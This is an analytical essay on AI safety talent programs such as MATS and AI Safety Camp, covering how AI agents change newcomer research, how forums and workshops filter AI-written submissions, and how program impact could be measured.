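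*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

However, a newcomer's project may be closer to METR's tasks than to everyday work at OpenAI. It usually involves a small public model, a few hundred lines of new code and a numerical result, and it doesn't require understanding a huge private codebase first. Agents do badly on the companies' hardest internal work, but they would probably do better on such projects.

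Anthropic's figures suggest how much of this work has already moved to AI. In September 2026, the company estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), "leads" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. The share was under 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

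The estimate's obvious weakness is that Claude did the rating. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then analyzed how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of automation. The estimate also covers AI development in general, not just alignment research. But if Claude can lead a quarter of the work at a leading AI company, it can probably do much of a typical beginner's project.

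### What a mentor can hand over

Reproducing a published result is the easiest part of a project to hand over to an AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model is given the code and data behind a paper and has to rerun everything. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. A newcomer can spend the first few weeks of a project getting somebody else's code to run.

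Agents are also good at improving something with a clear score. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model, either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, but it suggests that just switching to the newer model can shorten such work by almost half.

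The evidence on whether models can choose what to do next is mixed. According to gentic.news's summary of an Anthropic report, when models were tested on picking the next step in a research session, the best model's choice beat the human one 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But these are small decisions within a project that somebody has already chosen, and the summary still lists choosing problems and recognizing dead ends as human strengths.

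The evidence on larger decisions is less favorable to the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train models on mathematics and code by checking the answers automatically, while nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good idea.

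This is awkward for programs that scope projects tightly. The mentor chooses the question and often decides what the result means, while the newcomer does the work in between, which is what agents do best. AI Safety Camp moved in this direction when it let mentors pick the problems. Tight scoping made sense when running the experiment took most of the time, but it makes less sense when an agent can run the experiment in a day and the mentor's judgment is the bottleneck.

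Suppose a newcomer tests a sabotage monitor on 500 logs, with and without the agent's written reasoning. The research group still needs the result, but someone in the group could now describe the comparison to an AI assistant in a paragraph and check the output the same afternoon. A SPAR mentor who spends two to ten hours a week on a project gives it 26 to 130 hours over three months, which is a lot of time if the mentor only wants the result.

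The finding is worth as much as before, whoever produces it, but the newcomer's counterfactual effect shrinks because the group would have had the same answer without them. Agents also cost money. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, enough to pay for 920 hours of a fellow's time at the $25 an hour that Dovetail paid. Those are extreme users who presumably run many agents at once, and a newcomer's experiment would cost far less.

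The best reply may be that newcomers can use agents too. Someone who no longer spends three weeks on broken code could test the monitor on five kinds of sabotage, look for cases where it fails, and read a hundred logs to find out why. They could also check a risky idea, which might now take 30 hours instead of 100. The project would still have an end date, but the newcomer would make more of the decisions.

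Cheap AI agents could make streetlighting worse. One commenter on Wentworth's account, who wanted to build AI tools for alignment researchers, expected models to be much better at ordinary experimental safety work than at the core problems. If so, newcomers with agents will produce many more results of the kind that funders can already see, and Bob will have ten papers instead of one. Programs would then need to stop selecting or rewarding people by their number of papers.

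It is unclear whether programs have started to assign different work. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) sorts the projects on offer at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme. A project's theme doesn't show whether it still needs a person. An interpretability project, for example, may consist of running a known method on a new model or of working out what the method's failures mean. Someone could compare these lists with the ones from 2024 and record which decisions each project leaves to the newcomer. More simply, a mentor could give the project description to an AI agent for a day before offering the project to anyone.

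## Can useful newcomer work be found among forum posts and workshop papers?

Some useful newcomer work appears among forum posts and workshop papers, but a stranger has to read a lot to find it. The work on steering Llama 2 began as a forum post. Many more posts are ones that hardly anyone needed to read, and language models have made those much easier to write. Moderators and workshop organizers now filter more strictly, which saves readers time but also excludes some good work.

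### How each outlet sorts submissions

A LessWrong staff member reads every new user's first post or comment before it goes live, and rejects some of them. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, rejected posts and comments go on a public list, usually with a reason, so anyone can search the list for good work that the staff turned away.

In 2026 the site also tightened its rules on AI-written text. According to *New LessWrong editor*, software now scores each post for AI-written text and rejects any that score above a threshold, even if they come from established users. Those users must put AI text in labeled blocks, and first-time users can include almost none. Authors may still use AI for research, and people who don't write fluent English can have a model translate their own text word for word.

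Readers do the rest of the sorting by voting. A post's karma, its score from these votes, affects how long it stays on the front page, and votes from users with more karma count for more. Once a year, users also nominate, review and vote on posts from the previous year. This is probably a better test of usefulness than the first week's votes, but it only covers posts that someone remembers to nominate.

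The Alignment Forum is a more selective branch of the same site. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, people who want to become members need "significant trust" from existing members, which they can earn by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Having a job in alignment isn't enough.

Workshops review papers but require less of them than a main conference does. The ICML 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, for research on how models work internally, welcomed papers at any stage, including ones the main conference had already accepted. It is non-archival, so authors can still publish the same work elsewhere. Reviewers for the 2024 workshop did not know who the authors were, which should help newcomers because forum readers see an author's name before they read the argument.

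The 2026 workshop had 801 submissions and room to present about 200 of them as posters, or about a quarter. A few months earlier, NeurIPS accepted a similar share of papers to its main track, 5,290 of 21,575 (24.5%), according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). But the workshop also accepted papers as "virtual posters" if they met its standard and didn't fit in the room, so "accepted" on a CV could mean either kind of poster.

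Main conferences have also become too big to browse. At 20 minutes per paper, reading everything NeurIPS accepted would take about 1,760 hours, most of a working year. ICML 2026 was even bigger, with 23,918 submissions, but its spotlight papers ranked in the top 2.2%, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026). That leaves a list of about 500 papers, which a reader could at least skim.

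### What it costs to find a useful post

People who call a forum "low-signal" usually mean that they have to read too much to find anything useful. Suppose that 5 of 100 posts are useful to a particular researcher, and that every post takes 20 minutes to read. Reading all of them takes 2,000 minutes, or 400 minutes per useful post.

Suppose a moderator keeps 4 of the 5 useful posts and 19 of the other 95. The researcher reads 23 posts in 460 minutes, or 115 minutes for each useful one. That is much less time per useful post than reading all 100 would take, but the researcher misses one useful post. A weaker filter might keep 3 of the useful posts and 38 of the others.

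| Filter | Posts to read | Useful posts among them | Minutes per useful post |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 400 |
| Good | 23 | 4 | 115 |
| Weak | 41 | 3 | 273 |

The weak filter cuts reading time by less than a third and misses two of the five findings. It still helps a busy reader, but it is bad for the two newcomers whose work it excludes.

Their work is also unlikely to resurface. With the good filter, one of the 77 rejected posts is useful, and finding it takes up to 1,540 minutes. LessWrong's public list of rejected posts makes that search possible, but hardly anyone would have a reason to do it.

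More submissions make the problem worse even if the useful posts are as good as before. If language models add another 100 useless posts and the good filter keeps 20 of them, finding each useful post takes 215 minutes instead of 115. Moderators can be stricter, but then they will probably reject more good posts too. LessWrong's moderators had been letting in posts that were reasonably well written or earnest, and then voting down the poor ones. In *LW moderation* (2023), one of them similarly concluded that the right standard depended on how many new people were arriving.

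In practice, nobody spends 20 minutes on every post. LessWrong had 748 posts in November 2025, on all topics, and reading them at that pace would take about 250 hours. (The month was unusually busy because of a residency where writers had to publish daily.) Readers do most of their filtering by the title, the author and the first few lines. A moderator who reviewed many first posts a day advised new users to explain in about three sentences who the post is for and what its main point is. This is good advice, but it also means that a newcomer with a good experiment can lose readers because of a slow introduction.

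Karma is also a noisy guide to quality. One LessWrong moderator had seen obviously AI-written posts of no value reach about 20 karma, not far below the average of about 28 for posts from outside the residency that November.

### Posts that only criticize

One researcher complained that almost all theoretical posts on alignment forums find a flaw in somebody else's framework rather than propose a useful new one. After reading about twenty of these posts, the researcher found the next one easy to predict. The researcher thought academic-style alignment papers had much less of this problem.

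Criticism is useful when it gives people a reason to change course, as the tests of sparse autoencoders did for DeepMind's team. A post that only repeats a known objection doesn't do this. Posts criticizing famous proposals are tempting for newcomers because finding a weak assumption takes an afternoon, while fixing it may take years, and the post can still get plenty of votes.

### Too little outside review

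The article in Transformer argues more broadly that outsiders rarely check AI safety researchers' work because these researchers have built their own system of training, funding and publishing. Transformer is a publication about AI, and its main funder also pays for much AI safety work. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability don't engage enough with academic venues and so reinvent existing methods.

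Newcomers can easily make this mistake. A project can look useful to everyone in the program because nobody there knows that a linguist solved the problem years ago. An experienced reviewer from linguistics would probably notice, but a LessWrong reader may not know about the earlier work either.

David Krueger, an AI professor quoted in the article, has asked researchers outside academia why they don't publish at machine learning venues. They tend to answer that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write such papers, or that they are too busy. The first answer may be fine for a well-connected researcher, but a newcomer often knows only a mentor and a few teammates.

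Some readers of Transformer thought the criticism was out of date. One replied that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference. That is doubtful as a general claim, since about three in ten fellows from the 2024 rounds had no recorded publications of any kind.

Another reader, who runs an AI safety program and has supported interpretability teams at AI Safety Camp, agreed with the article. The organizer thought the field had a start-up mindset and spent too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions. Program organizers have an interest in saying the opposite, so the admission deserves some weight.

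Peer reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some now have ChatGPT do their reviews. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time for research on the newest models. A forum post can get a good objection the same day, but only if someone who knows the subject reads it, and a first post by an unknown author may get no comments.

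### How much of it do language models write?

NeurIPS (2026) provides some of the best figures on AI-written submissions. The conference's organizers used Pangram, a detector that splits a paper into passages of about 300 words and flags those that look AI-written. The table gives the share of papers in which Pangram flagged at least 90% of the passages.

| Type of paper | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
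| Position papers, which argue for a view | 11.9% | 42.7% |
| Papers on datasets and evaluations (samples) | 0.8% | 9.3% |

A flagged passage can still contain human writing, so these shares overstate the amount of AI text. When the organizers used passages of about 100 words instead, the 42.7% fell to 12.7%. Even so, they rejected 178 position papers, 18.4% of the total, without sending them to reviewers. For another 123, they asked the authors to show that they had done the substantive writing themselves. The rules had allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes.

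The organizers' main argument was that a language model can produce a polished paper that departs from what its authors meant, and that reviewers have to check the paper if the authors don't. ICLR's looser 2026 policy allows authors to use language models heavily if they disclose it, but the conference rejects papers that hide extensive use or contain invented references.

Forum posts have more in common with position papers than with papers about datasets, so LessWrong probably has a worse problem than most conferences. Its operators said that new content more than tripled during 2025 and that much of it broke the site's rules on AI text. One user counted 507 posts accepted in February 2026, but found only about a dozen in six months that moderators had rejected by hand for AI writing, because software had handled the vast majority of such cases.

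The interpretability workshop gives the closest view of research that newcomers might do. It had 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in late 2025 and 801 in 2026. The field also grew quickly in that time, so AI explains only part of the increase. But the chairs, who are experts, sometimes read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. They rejected 59 papers before review for abstracts that made no sense or citations to works that don't exist.

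Over 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-written, while the rejected papers had the most flagged text. Reviewers' dislike of the style may explain part of this gap, but the invented references suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

Some reviewers used AI too, and Pangram flagged every passage in 17% of the 2026 reviews. Among 24 mostly AI-written papers that had both AI-written and human reviews, the AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. That is a large gap, given that human reviewers gave such papers an average of 3.08. A workshop that relies on AI-written reviews will therefore accept more of the mostly AI-written papers it is trying to keep out.

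### Can AI-written posts contain good research?

Useful newcomer work can be found among forum posts and workshop papers. In the comments on *New LessWrong editor*, an established researcher said language models had helped substantially with several popular posts, including one that proposed a new direction for interpretability. The researcher worried about having to label them all as AI-written. Moderators looked at four of the posts and said the AI detector would have passed every one.

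A critic of the policy argued that LessWrong should judge posts by their content, because someone might spend weeks guiding an AI agent through a real alignment project and then see the write-up treated like careless AI text. A moderator replied in early 2026 that current models couldn't produce useful alignment research so easily that having a human expert check it and write it up would add significantly to the work. Agents have become considerably better at research since then.

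The rule still seems reasonable for newcomers, because it restricts only the writing. Someone who has spent three months on a project can spend two more days describing it in their own words, and will probably discover a few things they didn't understand. The rule is most likely to hurt people who have a good result but don't know the rule, and who never come back after an automatic rejection.

### Papers for the CV

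It is harder to show that people write papers mainly to fill a CV. At the interpretability workshop, single-author submissions rose from 9% of the total in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and one person was first author on six papers. Solo papers and papers by people with several first authorships contained more AI-generated text than average. Single-author papers at TMLR, a machine learning journal, increased thirteenfold in one year, and the journal decided to limit how many papers each researcher can submit. People who publish only alone will be limited to two a year unless they also review or edit for the journal.

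These figures don't show people's motives, and someone with six papers may just be using coding agents well. But newcomers have a reason to produce more papers, since programs and employers look at publication records and rarely have time to read every paper. A workshop paper can help with the next application even if nobody uses the result.

Some people resist the pressure to publish weak papers, such as the Dovetail organizer who thought they would waste readers' time. But this can make fellows' CVs look thinner than those of people who padded theirs. Reviewers could reduce the incentive to pad by asking applicants for their best piece of work and reading only that.

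### What fast posting is good for

Some influential alignment work appeared first on forums, so stricter filters could exclude important findings. Panickssery's first steering post, for example, came out a year before the conference version, and in that time people could copy the method, criticize it or try it on another model. LessWrong posts were also the most common kind of publication in the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, so a search that ignored them would miss much of what newcomers do.

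Quick posts are especially useful for null results. Kantamneni and Engels used one to describe how their apparent successes kept disappearing when they improved the comparison. A conference paper has little room for such an account, and reviewers may not find it very interesting, but it could save another newcomer weeks of repeating the same mistake.

This argument supports publishing quickly, but it doesn't require publishing everything on a forum, because a preprint comes out just as fast. The forum's advantages are that two pages are enough and that readers can reply underneath. A newcomer whose experiment failed in week five can write it up in a day and move on, whereas a full paper would take up much of the remaining time.

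### Can later filters contain the dilution?

Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, wants AI safety to grow much faster and thinks the field can handle the weaker work that comes with growth. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that grantmakers and second-stage programs can keep their standards high even if many weak applicants apply. If poor posts crowd a forum, moderators can reject more of them or change how karma affects visibility. Kidd also doubts that average quality has to fall, because most smart people don't work on AI safety yet. Even if it does fall, Kidd expects growth to be worthwhile.

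This is partly right but incomplete, as the reading example shows. Suppose the field doubles, and the second 100 posts contain 3 useful ones, compared with 5 in the first 100. The field has gained, since there are now 8 useful posts instead of 5. But each one takes 500 minutes to find, up from 400, so a researcher who can spare 2,000 minutes will find about 4 instead of 5. The new people also read, so the field may still find more in total if researchers share what they find.

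A commenter with long experience of assessing grants objected that people who are filtered out feel entitled to a place, learn to imitate the signs of quality, and put pressure on the institutions that rejected them, which makes every later filter less reliable. Kidd replied that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025 without much pressure from rejected applicants to lower its standards.

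The commenter pointed out that the falling acceptance rate doesn't settle the argument, because more competition gives people more reason to game the selection. Kidd's better evidence was that mentors' ratings, coding scores and later jobs had all improved. The commenter thought the typical fellow had become worse at thinking about AI risk, and that ratings had risen because more mentors wanted machine learning skill. Kidd largely agreed with that explanation but thought the change was good. So they mostly disagree about what MATS should select for, and selecting more strictly for either quality would not resolve that.

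Kidd's strongest filters also select people rather than findings. If MATS turns down someone who has written a useful post, the post doesn't become any easier to find. High standards at MATS protect its places and its mentors' time, but LessWrong readers still have just as many posts to sort through.

Having somebody read everything would help more. In the original example, one person would need about 26 extra hours to read the 77 posts that the good filter rejected, and would recover one finding. That is worthwhile if the finding saves another researcher a month, or about 160 hours, but seven people each doing the same search would use more time than the finding saves. So one person should do it and tell the others. Programs are well placed to pay for this because they already know which projects their newcomers have done. A mentor could make the job much quicker by adding two sentences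 to each project on who should care about the result and why.

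## Is a project worth doing if nobody uses its result?

A project whose result nobody uses can still be worth doing if it makes the newcomer a better researcher or helps them find out that they should do something else. People who run programs often defend them by saying that the product is the researcher, not the paper. Some alumni clearly did change careers because of a program. But it is hard to say how often this happens, because none of the 17 programs that an evaluator checked in 2026 had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part.

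With this defense, the original question also still applies to later papers. If a newcomer's first paper matters only because it leads to better ones, somebody eventually has to use one of those, because a field whose papers only trained their authors would achieve nothing.

### What participants get out of a camp

Before the interviews for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, Charlie Steiner guessed that the camp's value was 35% signaling, 25% research output and 15% learning. Afterwards, Steiner's estimate was 35% testing fit, 30% signaling and 15% research output. The exact percentages mean little, because they are one person's impressions of an unstated number of conversations. But Steiner valued research output less than before, and ranked testing fit first when it hadn't been in the original top three.

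Participants often valued what they had learned about themselves. Some decided that alignment research wasn't for them, which Steiner counted as a success. For others, the camp made the research feel "more real" and left them more confident that they could contribute. Steiner was cautious about crediting the camp for this, because people who apply are usually already getting more involved in AI safety.

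The camp's program coordinator agreed with these weights for the first five editions, but added that connections mattered a lot for some alumni. The coordinator also distinguished the camp's purpose from how it works. Even if the results matter less than testing fit, the organizers believed that participants made progress *because* they were seriously trying to do careful research together. If that is right, a camp that stopped caring about its results would also do worse at its other aims, including testing fit.

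Testing fit is useful because people are hard to judge in advance. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a 2023 post by Lawrence Chan, includes figures from an anonymous senior researcher who listed 60 junior people from meetings before 2021. The researcher rated from memory how promising each had seemed at the time, then how promising each seemed now. The average change was 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the standard deviation was 1.37, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Knowing how people turned out probably made the remembered ratings more accurate than the researcher's first impressions.

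A few months of work should reveal more about whether someone suits research than one meeting does, but a bad project can also mislead. Beth Barnes contributed an example to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. As a student research intern, Barnes didn't understand the supervisor's code and spent most of the summer on a simple bug that looked like a deep problem with an algorithm. Barnes concluded that technical research was a bad fit, but later led the evaluations team that became METR.

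A newcomer who gives up after a project hasn't necessarily learned whether alignment research suits them. Someone who spends three months sending harmful requests to old chat models may quit because the work is boring, but most researchers would find it boring too.

### Counting new researchers

The most detailed attempt to count the researchers a program produces is a 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp by Arb Research, a consulting firm. The assessment discloses at the top that the camp's organizers commissioned it. One of the firm's founders, Gavin Leech, is an alumnus of the camp, and the assessment uses Leech as its example of a typical researcher the camp produced. This is a clear conflict of interest, although the assessment includes some estimates unflattering to the camp.

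Arb Research collected two kinds of evidence. It surveyed participants from all the camps and got 24 replies, from about a tenth of them. Four respondents said that the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said that it nudged them in a direction they were already going. (The assessment later mentions five who called it pivotal, without explaining the difference.)

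Because people with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey, the firm also looked up the careers of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI before the camp but published at least one thing on it afterwards, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. Eight of them had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, so they had plausibly changed direction.

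| Evidence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| Survey, if it was pivotal for nobody else | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |
| First AI publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| Plausibly redirected by the camp | 8 of 101 | 8% |

Arb Research considered the last figure the most reasonable and estimated with 70% confidence that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. That range is a little narrow. Even if the firm judged all 101 people correctly, a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15% could produce eight in 101 by chance.

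The organizers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and the firm assumed 100 participants. Each new researcher would cost $12,000 with the small budget if 5% of participants become researchers, and $30,000 with the large budget if 10% do. These are the assessment's middle estimates, and other combinations range from $6,000 to $60,000. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to people learning to do AI safety research came to about $53,000 for a year. The camp looks cheap next to that, though the grants may support people at a later stage. The camp estimates also leave out the participants' time. At these rates, producing one new researcher takes 10 to 20 participants, or 1,000 to 2,000 hours of work if each puts in 100.

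The main difficulty is knowing what the eight people would have done without the camp. Every researcher publishes for the first time at some point, and the camp attracts people who are already interested. Arb Research acknowledged this problem, but some of its examples are persuasive. One of the eight, Fabien Roger, went on to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Sam Holton, who wrote the assessment with Misha Yagudin, had expected nearly all participants to be heading into the field anyway, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to the camp.

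The assessment deliberately excludes the quality of anyone's research, during the camp or later. The stated reason is that it is often unclear how much a piece of work helps with safety, or whether it mainly makes AI more capable. This is understandable, but the defense depends most on the quality of that research. If alumni count as successes when they publish something, those whose papers nobody needs are counted too.

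The value of a new researcher also depends on what the field lacks. Arb Research tentatively concluded that creating researchers was slightly better than funding a typical project, but noted that this would be wrong if money was scarcer than people. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025) argues instead that research isn't the talent in shortest supply. It says that programs choose and train people for research, which leaves fewer people for advocacy and for running organizations. It bases this on a small number of conversations with leaders in the field. If this is right, the most valuable alumni may be the ones who leave research, and a research project is a roundabout way to prepare them.

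### What MATS alumni credit

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the program had helped them. The most common answers were:

| Benefit | Mentions |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The 123 volunteers who replied gave 126 answers in total, so some gave more than one, and others may have given none.

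Alumni named skill most often, though only by two mentions, so the written takeaways under the table wrongly list connections and résumés first. The takeaways make more sense if one groups résumés, connections and references, which all help someone get hired without making them better at research. Together these have 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. Arb Research found something similar at AI Safety Camp, where 14 of 20 respondents had listed their project on later applications, and two thought it had been crucial for a grant or a job.

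The distinction matters because a fellow can benefit without the field gaining anything. If two equally good people apply for a job and one gets it because of a mentor's reference, that person is better off, but the employer would have hired an equally good researcher anyway. The field benefits if the reference helps the employer notice the better applicant or fill the job sooner. This benefit could be large, since employers learn so little about an applicant from a single meeting, but finding out would require asking employers, and these surveys asked only alumni.

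If alumni are right that the signal to employers is this valuable, that is also a reason to avoid pointless projects. A careful test of a sabotage monitor shows an employer that the applicant can run a fair comparison. If the project only ranks three obsolete chat models, the employer sees little beyond basic skills such as plotting results, and may question why the project went ahead.

### Seventeen programs, no comparison group

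In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety reviewed the public claims of 17 talent programs, including MATS, SPAR, AI Safety Camp, Apart Research and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The specialist used AI to find the figures and checked each one against the program's own page.

| What the program had published | Programs |
|---|---|
| Any comparison with people who didn't take part | 0 of 17 |
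| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 of 17 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 of 17 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 of 17 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 of 17 |

When programs did mention what would have happened without them, they relied on participants' answers. Some programs offered even less evidence. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and has raised $35 million, said that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role or giving the number of graduates. LASR Labs, a research program, claimed that 90% of its alumni went on to work in the field, but had published this figure only in recruitment posts.

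MATS did relatively well on openness, but the specialist noticed a problem in its 2024 survey, in which 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered alignment research without MATS, in which case MATS is partly measuring how well it picks people.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that not every fellow has to be someone who would otherwise have done something else. MATS picks the strongest applicants, and Kidd expected any who had a better option, such as a job at a good safety organization, to take it. This is a good argument that MATS is the best choice available to its fellows, but it doesn't show how much better MATS is than their second choice, and that difference is the program's effect.

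Kidd also pointed to testimony from founders and to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the 2024 survey in which most alumni with a publication thought the publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, one of the founders, had said that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". But alumni of AI Safety Camp told Arb Research that Apollo was among the projects they had pursued with people from the camp. Both accounts can be true, because Apollo may have needed people and help from both programs, but anyone who adds up the programs' reports about themselves will count Apollo twice.

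According to the audit, AI Safety Camp, which had little money, was the only program to publish a full outside assessment, and richer programs shared less. Kidd suspected that the camp commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had no strong reason to do the same. That is probably right, and it suggests that funders could get more assessments by insisting on them. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them, so newcomers can't read them when choosing between programs.

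At first Kidd thought the funder's own analysis might be better than an independent one, because evaluating AI safety work takes so much technical knowledge. Researchers still disagree, for example, about whether training models on human feedback has been good or bad for safety. After some pushback, Kidd agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be best, but expected such a team to be hard to hire.

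The audit had at least one quick effect. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps and wasn't among the 17, published an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. It also said it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

### Near misses

The audit recommended a *near-miss comparison*, in which a program compares the people it barely admitted with those it barely rejected. If admission near the cutoff is mostly luck, the two groups start out about equally promising, and any later difference is roughly the program's effect. Researchers have studied early-career grants and a start-up accelerator this way. Programs already have the applicants' scores, and anyone can look up who has published or is working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Programs would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis to use the data, but nobody would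 have to fill in a survey.

Suppose that 60 of 100 people who just got in go on to publish, compared with 45 of 100 who just missed. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 points. The true effect could therefore be anything from 1 point to 29. The program probably helps people publish, but it may help a great deal or hardly at all.

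A single cohort has far fewer borderline cases. With 20 people on each side, the same percentages mean that 12 of the accepted people published and 9 of the rejected people did. If three more of the rejected people had published, there would be no difference. The margin of error grows to 31 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a large benefit to considerable harm.

| People on each side | Margin of error | Chance of detecting a true 15-point effect |
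|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 points | 16% |
| 100 | 14 points | 57% |
| 170 | 11 points | 80% |

A program that raises publication rates by 15 points would therefore usually get an inconclusive result from one cohort, which a careless reader could take as proof that it doesn't work. Detecting a smaller rise, from 45% to 50%, would take about 1,560 people on each side, or 13 rounds of MATS even if every fellow were a borderline case. Several programs could pool their data, but they would learn only their average effect, not which of them works.

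The groups also have to be similar at the start. As evidence that they would be, the audit cited the senior researcher's ratings from *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. Those ratings are weak support because they came from one person's memory of single meetings, not from scored applications. Application data do help predict who will publish, as MATS found with its own fellows. So a program would have to compare people very close to the cutoff, or estimate how publication rises with the score on each side and look for a jump at the cutoff. That method, called *regression discontinuity*, generally needs even more people.

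MATS has no obvious cutoff. In summer 2026, applicants for empirical work first got a single score, and about the top 600 went on to apply to individual mentors. Most people just above that line were later rejected, so comparing them with people just below it would reveal very little about the program. Each mentor or group of mentors then ranked applicants separately. The best comparison would be between people on a waitlist and the last people who got an offer from the same mentors.

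Many rejected applicants also try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of applicants for that round had applied before, and mentors ranked 15% of these returning applicants as candidates, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. In the invented example, if 20 of the 100 near misses got in a year later and benefited as much as everyone else, 48 of the near misses would publish instead of 45, and the measured effect would shrink from 15 points to 12. Others will join a different program. The comparison would therefore measure the effect of getting in now rather than later or somewhere else. That fits Kidd's claim that MATS speeds people up fairly well, and the specialist suggested measuring how long each group takes to find a first job in the field.

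One commenter wanted MATS to go further and admit some of its best applicants by lottery, which would make the groups comparable without arguing about scores. Kidd objected that the mentors are volunteers who only want to work with the strongest applicants, and that there may be only a few years left before human-level AI, so each cohort matters. Results would also take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but as the specialist pointed out, they don't apply to near misses from earlier rounds, because those decisions have already been made.

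Someone who works with ML4Good raised a better objection. Its programs have about 15 participants but exist mainly for the best three, who often seem to achieve more than the other twelve combined. A near-miss comparison looks only at people near the bottom of the list, so it leaves out those three. The specialist replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without any program. Both could be right, and neither offered data. A funder can use a near-miss comparison to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the program should exist.

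A program could also easily run the comparison privately and publish it only if the result was good. To prevent this, the program could publicly register beforehand which outcomes it will measure and how it will analyze them, and have somebody who doesn't know who was admitted look up what each person went on to do.

### Would make-work teach as much?

Even if a good study showed that programs turn people into researchers, the projects could still be pointless, and participants might learn just as much from them as from useful ones. The closest evidence comes from biology teaching, where some universities have replaced standard lab exercises with real research that a whole class does together.

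*Length of course-based undergraduate research experiences (CURE) impacts student learning* (2023) compared three kinds of biology course among about 1,500 students at 19 institutions: traditional lab courses, traditional courses with a short research module, and courses with research throughout. The full-length version had the largest effects on experimental design, interest in a research career and plans to do more research. The three were about equal on the other outcomes, including knowledge and grades. The short module mostly did no better than traditional labs.

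This suggests that real research teaches some of what a future researcher needs, if it lasts long enough. But the study had only 22 instructors, so some of the differences may be due to who taught which course. It also doesn't show why research helps. Students may learn more because the result matters to someone, or because they have to design experiments and deal with failed ones.

Cooper, Blattman and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Broadly Relevant Novel Discoveries on Student Project Ownership*, found that students in a research course felt more ownership of their projects than students in a traditional lab did. Students who thought they were discovering something new that mattered to other people felt more ownership, but so did students who thought they were collaborating. The students reported all of this themselves, and feeling that a project is yours isn't the same as being good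 at research.

One group of biologists tried to isolate the effect of usefulness by teaching three versions of a course for students who weren't majoring in biology. In the first, students investigated new questions and sent their presentations to a researcher on campus. In the second, students also investigated new questions, but nobody outside the class received the results. The third had neither new questions nor an outside recipient. The biologists concluded that discovery and usefulness to others might not matter much for non-majors.

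If that were true in general, make-work would train people nearly as well as real research. But several education researchers, some of whom had helped write the usual definition of a research course, doubted that the three versions were different enough to compare. They didn't think that emailing a presentation to someone at the same university made it useful to science, or that five lab sessions were enough for a discovery. The students apparently agreed, since all three groups rated their course about equally new and relevant, so the experiment couldn't show much either way.

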